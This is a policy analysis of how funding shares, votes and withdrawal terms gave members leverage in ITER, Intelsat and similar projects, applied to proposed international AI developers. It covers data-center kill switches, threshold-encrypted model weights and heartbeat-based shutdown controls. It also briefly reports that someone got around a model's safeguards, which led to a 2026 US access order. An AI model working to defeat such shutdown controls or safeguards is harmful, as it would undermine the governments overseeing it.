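The United States helped start ITER in the 1980s and dropped out in 1998 because the planned reactor would cost about $10 billion. Leaving cost little because construction had not begun. The General Accounting Office's *Fusion Research* (1999) put the cost of winding up American participation at $19.3 million.

Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about $5 billion. In January 2003 the United States announced that it would return. It expected to pay about 10 percent of the construction cost, or $500 million over eight years (Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration*). The American exit may have helped lead to the cheaper design, since the others had to do without American money, but they also had good reason to cut their own costs.

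China, India and South Korea joined as well, and Canada dropped out. When the members signed a treaty in 2006, they made it much harder to leave. The European Union, which hosts ITER through its atomic energy body Euratom, agreed to pay about 45 percent of the construction cost, and each of the other six members about 9 percent. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) sets out the exit terms:

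- No member may give notice during the first ten years.
- The host may not withdraw at all.
- A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost.
- A member that leaves once the reactor is operating also owes its share of the cost of dismantling it.

The ITER treaty took effect in October 2007, and members other than the host have been free to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, when much of the construction was already under way. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the notice. When a member leaves, the only large cost it avoids is its share of future operating costs.

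These terms apply the first defense from bargaining theory, making departure worse for the member that leaves. They do less to discourage withholding contributions, because the treaty's articles don't take away the vote of a member in arrears, and they send a dispute to arbitration only if both sides agree.

The first test came within months, when Congress provided nothing for the US contribution to ITER for 2008. President George W. Bush had asked for $160 million for ITER, but in December 2007 Congress approved only $10.7 million, for related research. Raymond Orbach, the official in charge, wrote to ITER that the United States was firmly committed but would have to postpone its cash payment for the year. The total US commitment was then $1.1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*.

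In April, Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee warned that the United States might owe $750 million if it defaulted on ITER (AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008)). Robert Aymar, who had led ITER before moving to CERN, argued in Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* that a country cannot really be a partner if it assumes it can do everything alone.

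Congress does not seem to have wanted concessions from the other members. It was cutting other physics projects at the same time, and it later resumed payments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, the United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion, adjusted for inflation, by the end of 2023. In 2003 it had expected to contribute $500 million.

ITER's rising cost shows a drawback of strong exit penalties. Members promised a share of the construction cost, so their obligations have grown with it. In July 2024 ITER announced that the reactor would not be fully operational until 2039 and would cost another $5.2 billion. A member with a 9 percent share would owe about $470 million of that, and leaving would not cancel the obligation. Changes to the total budget need unanimous approval, which gives each member some protection but also lets any member hold up money the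 project needs.

ITER's members contribute mostly equipment. The United States, for example, is responsible for hardware in 12 of the reactor's systems. Members spend much of the money at companies and laboratories at home, which gives some politicians a reason to keep paying. But a missing magnet or cooling system is harder to replace than missing cash, so a country that falls behind can delay all the others.

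### Intelsat: giving up control in stages

When Intelsat began, the United States could outvote all the other members combined. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed temporary agreements to build a global satellite network. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which planners estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted some long domestic calls, including calls to Hawaii, which helped give the United States about 60 percent of the votes at the start.

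Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent of the vote however many countries joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members, which the United States could not get without at least some European support. If members were deadlocked after 60 days, this additional requirement fell to 8.5 percent for certain decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

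In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States also had much influence outside the votes, because Comsat, a private American company set up by law, managed the network. Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the members signed the agreements.

Intelsat's members invested in the network and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Their companies could also win contracts if they offered competitive prices and quality. This made withholding payment much less attractive than at the UN. A government that refused to pay for its telephone traffic would mainly have endangered its own service, and leaving would have meant giving up a profitable investment.

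Forethought gives several reasons why the United States, which could have built the satellites alone, accepted limits on its power. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race, and a system shared with other countries would be better propaganda than an American one. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a group for the best terms they could get.

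The main concession was a promise to negotiate permanent agreements later. The United States expected its technical lead to shrink, and it was willing to give up some influence later in exchange for control over the most important early choices. One such choice was to use satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth. These satellites needed simpler ground stations and so suited poorer countries, which Washington wanted to win over.

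At ELDO's crisis meeting in April 1966, the Belgian foreign minister, Pierre Harmel, complained that the Americans had refused to treat Europe as an equal partner in Intelsat because Europe had nothing to add to their programs. He wanted a European rocket partly to correct this. A better outside option was supposed to improve Europe's position within Intelsat, which it had already joined.

By 1969 Intelsat covered the whole world. That year its members began negotiating the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, no matter how much the United States used the network, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. They also created a procedure for approving separate regional systems, which the temporary agreements had not allowed.

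Intelsat then began losing business to competitors. Domestic satellites took some in the 1970s, regional systems took more in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Members could use these alternatives without leaving Intelsat. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and because its rules barred it from charging different prices, it had to cut them in poorer countries too. The American government also lost much of its political interest in the network when the Cold War ended. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

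Revenue from customers protected Intelsat from political disputes over dues, but only while those customers had few other choices. This fits Phillip Lipscy's argument that organizations lose bargaining power when members can find substitutes. Intelsat had already built the network its members wanted, however, so it would be unfair to call it a failure.

### What separated the survivors from ELDO

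The cases differ in what a departing member could take away and what it would lose:

| Case | What members had already built | Could the others replace its contribution? | Could it manage without the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain at ELDO, 1966 | A working first stage; the upper stages were unfinished | Not easily | Yes, with its own rocket or American ones |
| Britain at CERN, 1985–88 | A new accelerator close to completion | Yes, with cash or budget cuts | No equivalent accelerator at home |
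| United States at ITER, 1998 | A design | Yes, by choosing a cheaper design | It did not need the reactor soon |
| United States at ITER, 2008 | Construction was just starting | With difficulty, because it was making equipment | No equivalent reactor at home |
| United States at Intelsat, 1969–73 | A global network | Not easily | It could build satellites but needed foreign ground stations |

Members that could build the technology alone did not always leave. The United States was better placed to go alone in satellites than Britain was in rockets, but a satellite network is worth little if nobody else connects to it. Britain needed the other members much less. One of its main reasons for founding ELDO had been to get into the European Community, but France had vetoed its entry.

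Money already spent mattered mostly because it reduced what was left to pay. Near the end of construction, a member can pay a little more and get a finished machine. At ELDO this argument helped keep a poor project going. In 1966 the Italian minister said that stopping the rocket might cost as much as completing it, and the members continued the project for several more years.

Legal penalties had mixed results. ELDO's members told Britain that it had a duty to finish the program, but they still had to reduce its share of the costs to keep its cooperation. At ITER, the United States missed a payment only months after the treaty took effect, but it stayed and later resumed paying. The construction debt probably gave it a reason to stay, though American scientists and companies working on the project also wanted the project to continue.

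CERN was the most able to refuse a member's demands because its members paid their dues in cash. It could absorb a lost contribution by spreading the loss across its budget or slowing its work, whereas ELDO needed to keep the country that built its rocket's first stage. But in-kind contributions can win political support that cash does not. A joint project could get some of that support without the same risk by ordering important parts from two countries, although this would cost more.

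These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. CERN, for example, had both replaceable contributions and a working machine. ELDO also faced a technical problem that its members might not have solved even if all of them had stayed loyal.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A particle accelerator can remain useful for decades, but the chips used to train AI lose much of their value within a few years, so a joint AI developer would have to keep buying new ones. It might never reach the point where members have paid most of the cost and only need to finish the job, so its largest funder could threaten to withhold money for each new purchase. A ten-year bar on withdrawal like ITER's might also span several generations of AI systems, and governments might refuse to commit for that long.

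AI is also easier to take away than rocket hardware. When Britain threatened to leave ELDO, it could keep Blue Streak but not the French and German stages. Anyone who copied a joint developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the finished product, provided they had enough compute to run it. ITER goes further than most projects in sharing knowledge. Its members must give one another permanent, royalty-free licenses to the technology they develop, for use in public fusion research. Similar rights for members of a joint AI developer could help a departing member compete with it.

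A joint AI developer would also differ from these projects because companies lead AI development and own most of the advanced chips, whereas governments controlled the rockets that launched Intelsat's satellites. A government with strong AI companies could leave the joint developer and rely on them instead. No member of CERN could have asked a domestic company to run a rival accelerator of the same size.

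Some differences favor cooperation. Forethought points out that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Those allies could demand better terms than Europe got in 1964, and the United States would lose more by breaking with them. AI might also earn far more than satellites did, which would give members more to share.

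But a government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage might leave even if it would lose a lot of money. Satellites were also useful to armed forces, but the American military kept separate systems for its secret communications, and Intelsat could still serve everyone else. It is much less clear whether a joint AI developer could separate civilian and military uses, because the same model may be able to do both.

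## What published plans for a joint AI developer say about money and exit

Researchers have published several plans for a joint AI developer. The plans cover who would own it, what it would build and how it would keep its systems safe. Most contain little about what would happen if a member stopped paying or left.

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He proposes an organization modeled on Intelsat to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would found it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models on their own. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and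 expects many of its details to be wrong, but he includes a draft treaty that sets out the proposed rules.

Other plans would do without the United States. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join as founders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies, which it calls bridge powers. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) makes the same case and was published after the United States had briefly cut off Europe's access to an advanced American model.

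Two further proposals deal with the same problems, though neither is for a joint developer in the strict sense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that would stop countries from building AI far more capable than people until they could do so safely. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AI development to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

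### Who would pay

Forethought would divide ownership of the developer as follows:

| Owner | Share | Pays for it? | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 percent | Yes, in stages | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent | No | Unclear |

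The founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so the United States would supply 78 percent of their money (52 of every 67 dollars), compared with 22 percent of the UN's regular budget. If it stopped paying, the eight other founders would have to pay about four and a half times as much to cover the same costs. Even if later investors bought the whole 23 percent at the founders' price, the United States would still have supplied 58 percent of the money.

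Cost forecasts vary widely. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and doubts that governments would easily invest that much in one project. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. These forecasts are for different years and may not count the same things. A 52 percent share would be $520 billion of the $1 trillion training run, or about $3.4 billion of the $6.6 billion one. A few rich countries could fairly easily replace the smaller sum.

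Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. Most of this would come from the EU budget, national governments and private partners, and would be committed at the start. The laboratory could also earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare chips.

Funding the laboratory through the EU budget would offer some protection against withholding, because a government that disliked the laboratory could not easily hold back only the part of its EU contribution that paid for it. The United States, by contrast, can pay for some UN peacekeeping missions and skip others. A government could still refuse to make its separate national contribution.

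The laboratory would soon have to ask its members to add to the initial sum, because AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The sum is also small by industry standards. Abecassis and colleagues report that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

In the partnership that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe, members would share the costs, and each could contribute what it had most of. Sweden, for example, might provide low-carbon electricity and researchers, while other countries provided more chips or specialized data. Such contributions can be harder to replace than cash, as ELDO found with Britain's rocket.

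The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is the only one of these plans to use assessed contributions in the UN's sense. The members of an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would pay them. The council would set the scale of assessments by consensus, so neither country would owe more than it had agreed to pay. Many other countries could join without contributing to the regular budget. This arrangement would be simple to run, but if the two powers split the bill equally and one stopped paying, the budget would lose half its funding.

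Bostrom would avoid government dues altogether by raising money from investors. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would first prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions stable enough to survive rivalry between countries. It also proposes an international laboratory called GUARD. In a comment on the plan, a reader made a suggestion similar to Bostrom's, that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions to its models, as companies do, which might make the industry more willing to support it.

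### Who would decide

Forethought's plan ties votes to ownership, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought justifies this as necessary to get the United States to join. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

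If the United States held exactly 52 percent of the votes, it would need almost 15 percent more for a major decision. The eight other founders together have 15 percent, so the United States would need the support of either all eight or some of the countries that bought shares later.

The draft treaty is weaker than the proposal it is meant to put into effect, because it leaves out the requirement for six founders to agree. It also gives companies no votes, which could push the American share of the vote well above 52 percent. If companies bought all of the 23 percent for sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. If the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the American share would be 78 percent. In both cases the United States could make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty.

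This is probably a drafting oversight, since MacAskill wanted the other founders to have a real check on American power. Holding the American vote at 52 percent or adding the founders' requirement to the treaty would easily fix it.

Small founders might also have less influence than the list of members suggests. Only countries that had supplied more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board. If the eight split the 15 percent equally, each would supply about 1.9 percent and qualify. But if larger economies paid more, a country such as New Zealand might not.

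*Building CERN for AI* proposes a governing board with one representative from each member country. Votes could be weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would stay out of daily management, partly because governments with influence over particular programs might favor their own industries. ELDO's members favored their own industries when they kept the French second stage.

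Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the Executive Council could take new action only if every member agreed. Each member could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. The United States and China would therefore have equal power regardless of what each paid, and other countries would have no vote on the council unless those two let them join.

Bostrom would allow voting power to differ from financial ownership. He gives the example of three classes of share that earn the same profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If investors held a million one-vote shares and a few founders held a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the founders would own about 0.1 percent of the company and have half of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, and might limit any one foreign country to 20 percent of the shares. But shares with unequal votes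 could also let a government keep control without paying most of the cost.

### Where the compute would be

Under Forethought's plan, half of the developer's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Electricity is generally cheaper in the United States, and companies there could add generating capacity more easily. The American government would also be more likely to join if it hosted so much of the project. The United States would then be the largest funder and host half of the chips.

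MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centers after the project has built AGI, and he proposes two defenses. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The developer would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

The United States would need five other founders to unlock the weights, while the eight others could unlock them without the United States. A model normally has to be unlocked to run, so this would protect stored copies better than models already in use. MacAskill includes the idea only if it is technically feasible, and he does not say whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. The draft treaty includes neither defense, though it makes the developer the legal owner of its models.

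Bostrom explains in more detail how countries might share control of a data center. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages, and the data center would keep running only while it received enough of them. If there were nine countries and four messages were required, five countries could stop sending them without any effect, but the data center would shut down if a sixth stopped. This would protect the project from a hostile host without letting one unhappy member close it.

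Bostrom would also spread data centers across several countries so that no government could seize all of them. The company's host country would still have considerable power, even if it contributed no money, because it could ban a product, restrict exports or halt development for safety reasons. Bostrom therefore wants the host to promise in advance not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. He also hopes that politically influential people would buy shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a takeover.

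The mid-sized economies have a different problem because they start with few chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Their plan would let the partnership rent chips at first, but have it rely as little as possible on compute that is located in non-member countries or foreign-owned. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey rely on distributed training, which lets data centers in several countries work on the same model. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models, and distributed training would not increase the number of chips Europe has.

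If training were distributed across each country's own data centers, the members would each keep their own chips if one left. A single shared site would be more efficient in some ways but would give its host much more power over the other members.

### What happens if a member stops paying

None of these plans has a detailed equivalent of Article 19. Forethought's plan requires members to contribute money, goods or services, but its draft treaty has no article on arrears, no payment deadline, no interest on late contributions, and no rule on when a debtor would lose its vote.

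The draft treaty would also let the United States, the largest funder, block any penalty against itself. Enforcing the organization's agreements counts as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have at least 52 percent. Smaller founders would have no such protection. By contrast, Article 19 of the UN Charter sets a fixed limit on arrears that does not depend on the debtor's consent.

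Because members would own shares, the developer could use a simpler penalty, diluting the stake of any member that didn't buy newly issued shares. Suppose it had 100 shares, of which the United States owned 52, and issued 100 more to pay for new chips. If the United States bought none of them, its stake would fall to 26 percent and it would lose its majority without anyone voting to punish it. Such dilution is routine in companies, and it would happen in Bostrom's plan unless the company's charter prevented it. Forethought's treaty instead fixes the founders' shares as percentages and doesn't explain what happens to them if a founder doesn't pay for the next training run.

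Dilution would not replace the missing money. The developer would still need someone else to buy the new shares, and investors might be reluctant after its largest funder had refused.

Petropoulos and colleagues say more about discipline. Their European laboratory could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, in extreme cases, expel it. They list unauthorized technology transfers and deliberate obstruction as serious breaches. A government that withheld payment to change the laboratory's decisions might count as obstructing it, but the membership and funding chapters set no specific penalty for unpaid contributions. Members could therefore dispute whether late payment is misconduct or just a budget problem, a distinction that has mattered at the UN.

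The articles on governance, disputes and withdrawal in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues contain no penalty for arrears either. The Executive Council could respond to a violation by calling for sanctions or requiring a country to give up AI hardware. But the council acts by consensus, so if the United States or China were in arrears, that country would apparently have to agree that it had broken the rules. These measures also seem designed for secret AI projects and would be poorly suited to unpaid dues.

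Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do not discuss non-payment, which is understandable in a short post arguing for the partnership. But the founders would have to agree on how to handle non-payment before they bought chips together.

### What happens if a member leaves

Scher and colleagues propose by far the fullest exit terms. A country could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Older arms control treaties use the same wording, which in practice lets each government judge for itself. The country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

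During those 12 months, the withdrawing country would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. It would have to either move its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places that the Executive Council approved, or permanently disable them. The rule would cover any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. For the United States or China, that would mean giving up almost all of its AI industry.

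A country that left would still be subject to enforcement. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could take what the treaty calls protective actions, such as cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, after milder measures such as economic sanctions, except in emergencies. A member could act without the Executive Council's prior approval, but the council would review the action afterwards.

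Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements for chips go further than the exit clauses they found in existing treaties, and that heavy penalties may fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to continue its nuclear program.

They therefore describe some stronger options, which they left out of the treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centers. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses. Countries could also put important data centers in a third country, which could confiscate or destroy them if a party withdrew. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as one example of how governments might prohibit superintelligence, so negotiators could adopt any of these additions.

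In an online discussion of the draft, a reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and wanted more explicit sanctions. The reader also doubted that any superpower would give a body so much power with no way to take it back, since even a president who feared superintelligence would have to persuade other politicians and business leaders to accept the loss. If China proposed the agreement, the United States might suspect that China was trying to slow it down.

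One of the draft's authors replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal clauses and that he had little confidence in these terms. He expected governments to negotiate over them at length. But he thought leaders worried enough to sign would find leaving unattractive. Members would have chips to run existing AI models, while countries outside might get no chips, or the coalition might disrupt their AI projects. MIRI has likewise argued elsewhere that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could be effective without every country joining.

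This answer is more convincing for small countries than for the United States and China, the two that the agreement depends on. The coalition could easily deny chips to a country that makes none, but it would be much weaker if either of those two left. For them, the argument rests mainly on their leaders' fear of superintelligence, which a later government might not share.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join, in his case for a partnership of American allies and companies. That incentive would give the United States more leverage over its allies than they would have over it.

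Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal article, although about three quarters of organizations with weighted votes have one. Whether a member could leave would probably depend on the general law of treaties, which is unclear on this point. The draft also does not settle whether a departing member would keep its shares, get its investment back or have to leave its data centers running.

Some of the treaty's other rules would still hurt a country that left. Members have the right to buy the most advanced chips, and a country that left would presumably lose that right. If it then trained very large models without permission, it would no longer be in good standing, and the members would stop trading AI products with it. These penalties would threaten the United States less than other members, because American companies design most of the chips and half of the developer's data centers would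 be in the United States.

The other founders would also have some leverage. MacAskill suggests they could persuade the United States to join by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, to supply China instead, or to start a rival project. Presumably they could make the same threats if the United States later tried to leave. The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, so every government would have another chance to bargain over its share.

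For the European laboratory, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest following CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding before they can leave. That commitment would outlast the first generation of chips and probably most of the second. The group prefers to set the laboratory up as a joint undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies, because negotiating a new international organization could take too long. EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN's treaty would not cover the laboratory, so the founders would have to write the seven-year commitment into the laboratory's own rules.

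A shareholder in Bostrom's company could leave by selling its shares. The company would keep the money it had raised, and the buyer would get the votes. Exit would therefore be much less disruptive than from a treaty organization, unless the seller also hosted the company's data centers or controlled its chip supply.

The main terms compare as follows:

| Plan | Who pays | Who decides | Where the compute is | If a member does not pay | If a member leaves |
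|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | United States, eight other founders, later investors | Votes follow ownership; two thirds for major decisions | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | No rule | No rule |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU budget, governments, private partners | Governments, with votes partly based on investment | Mainly Europe | General power to suspend or expel; no specific penalty | Long commitment suggested, like CERN's seven years |
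| Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey | Members share costs | Members share key decisions; no vote shares | Spread across members | No rule | No rule |
| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council members, at first the United States and China | Council consensus | Monitored sites in member countries | No specific penalty | 12 months' notice; remove or disable chips; enforcement continues |
| Bostrom | Investors | Shareholders, within the host's laws | Spread across several countries | No dues to withhold | Sell the shares |

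## Testing a joint AI developer against its largest funder: a worked scenario

No joint AI developer exists, so nobody has seen how one would cope with pressure from its largest funder. Any answer has to be inferred from other organizations and from the published plans.

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52 percent of the developer, eight other founding countries would together own 15 percent, and later investors would own 23 percent. Countries in good standing would get the last 10 percent free. Suppose the developer needs $90 billion a year once investors have bought all the shares for sale. Each paid percentage point then costs $1 billion a year, and the United States pays $52 billion. Before any later investors join, the nine founders pay a total of $67 billion. The dollar amounts are only an example, but their ratios follow from the plan.

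### The cost of replacing the largest funder

If a member that pays 22 percent of a UN agency's budget stops paying, the others can replace the money by paying 1.28 times as much (100 divided by 78). For the developer, the answer depends on who else has paid in:

| Case | Largest funder pays | Others, to replace it | Largest funder, to pay for everything alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | 22 of 100 | 1.28 times as much | 4.55 times as much |
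| Developer, if all owners paid for their shares | 52 of 100 | 2.08 times | 1.92 times |
| Developer, with a tenth of the shares free | 52 of 90 | 2.37 times | 1.73 times |
| Developer, with only the founders paying | 52 of 67 | 4.47 times | 1.29 times |

The first and last rows are nearly the reverse of each other. A country that pays 22 percent of an agency's budget would have to spend about four and a half times as much to run a copy of the agency alone. In the developer's early years, the United States could fund the whole project for 1.29 times what it already paid, while the eight other founders would have to raise their combined spending from $15 billion to $67 billion.

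Whether the eight could afford that depends on what AI costs. Their combined national income is roughly $20 trillion a year, so another $52 billion would be about 0.25% of it. But American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and have spent more since. The developer the eight rescued would have less than a quarter of that budget and might not stay ahead for long.

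If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as Forethought expects on current trends, the eight would have to raise another $776 billion without the United States. That is nearly 4 percent of their combined annual national income, and they would probably struggle to raise it in time.

### When the United States would need a threat

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. It could also block any major decision, because these need two thirds of the votes and the other members have only 48 percent. It would therefore need threats only to force a major decision through. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to release a model, and whether to hand the developer's intellectual property to private companies.

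Suppose the developer has finished a new model. The United States wants to release it at once because it fears China is catching up, but four other founders want six more months of safety tests. Under Forethought's proposal, six of the nine founders have to agree to a release, so the four can block it. If the United States were the one that wanted to wait, it could simply vote no.

### Threat one: withholding payment

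The United States might refuse to pay until the others agreed to release the model. If the founders were the only ones paying, the developer would lose 78 percent of its income. It could keep using the chips it had already bought but would have to stop ordering new ones.

Delay would probably hurt an AI developer more than a UN agency. Closing a literacy program for a year does real harm, but the program can usually resume the same work afterward. An AI developer that stops buying chips for a year may find that a rival has overtaken it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Trump administration's review of international organizations, during which it stopped most payments to the UN, lasted eleven months, longer than that lead.

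The United States would lose that lead too, as long as it kept its promise not to train the most advanced models outside the project. This dispute would also end after six months, when the tests were finished. A reserve of $26 billion, half a year of American payments, would be enough to keep the developer running until then. The four founders could reasonably refuse if the developer had such a reserve, but otherwise they might decide that the tests were not worth the lost chip orders.

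### Threat two: leaving

An American withdrawal would take more than money from a joint AI developer. When the United States left UNESCO, the agency kept its offices, staff and World Heritage list. But half of the joint developer's chips would be on American soil, and an American company would probably have built its models, since Forethought suggests hiring a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That company's engineers would still know how to build the next model, regardless of who owned the existing ones.

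The other founders would keep the remaining chips but only 22 percent of the founders' money. If nothing else changed, a training run that had used all of the developer's chips would take them about twice as long.

A notice period would help the founders who stay behind, but Forethought's draft treaty doesn't have one. For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice periods in about seven out of ten agreements in an earlier study. He reasons that a country might need to leave quickly if a rival outside the agreement started building a large data center. The fastest such center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one that uses a gigawatt of power is planned to take 12. The remaining founders would need a longer notice period because in four months they could replace one data center at best, and only if they already had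 the chips and electricity.

After leaving, the United States would still owe whatever it had already promised to pay. Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that leaving a treaty ends a state's future obligations but does not cancel the ones it already has. The WHO has the same legal claim to its unpaid American dues and has not been able to collect them.

The others could also retaliate. Forethought suggests that, besides withholding chipmaking machines, they might ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. Withholding the machines would hurt the United States badly in the long run, but it would not affect the chips already in American data centers, so it would be less effective in a dispute that lasts only months.

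### Threat three: leaving to start a national program

The most serious threat would be to leave, let American companies train advanced models again, and pay for a national program. No UNESCO member ever threatened to build a rival that could make UNESCO irrelevant.

In this case the other founders would lose the money, the chips and the main purpose of the project. Forethought wants the developer to have at least a temporary monopoly so it can slow down or pause when the technology becomes dangerous. If the United States raced ahead on its own, neither side could safely pause.

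That would be bad for the United States too, so the threat is credible only if its leaders think they would win the race or the dangers are exaggerated. In the terms of the bargaining example, a government that worries less about safety has a better outside option. It could win concessions on safety from the other members because they care about safety more.

Powerful governments have left an organization to rebuild it on terms they preferred. Helfer recounts that the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade when they created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. Developing countries, which had received special benefits under the old agreement, had to accept a broad package of obligations that favored the United States and Europe in order to join the new organization. A government that took its chips and companies out of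 a joint AI developer could similarly invite the other members to join a new one on terms that favored it.

### The American order of June 2026

A host state can pressure a developer without withholding money or leaving, by preventing people in other countries from using the developer's models. The United States did this to a private company in June 2026.

On 2 June Anthropic gave several European organizations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities that defenders can use to find flaws in their own software. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that these organizations included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)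 said the order did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered the problem minor.

The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Using servers in another country made no difference. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions."

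The Commerce Department had told Anthropic by private letter that it needed an export license. Such letters are fairly common, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had concluded in three opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

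The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of trusted partners, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the group as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove reports that the company also said it would let the government test its most advanced models before release.

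If an American company built or ran a joint developer's models, a similar order could stop staff from the eight other founding countries from working on them. In the dispute over safety tests, the United States could cut off the four countries that opposed the release and exempt everyone else. It would keep paying its share and using the model, so it would lose much less than if it withheld money or left.

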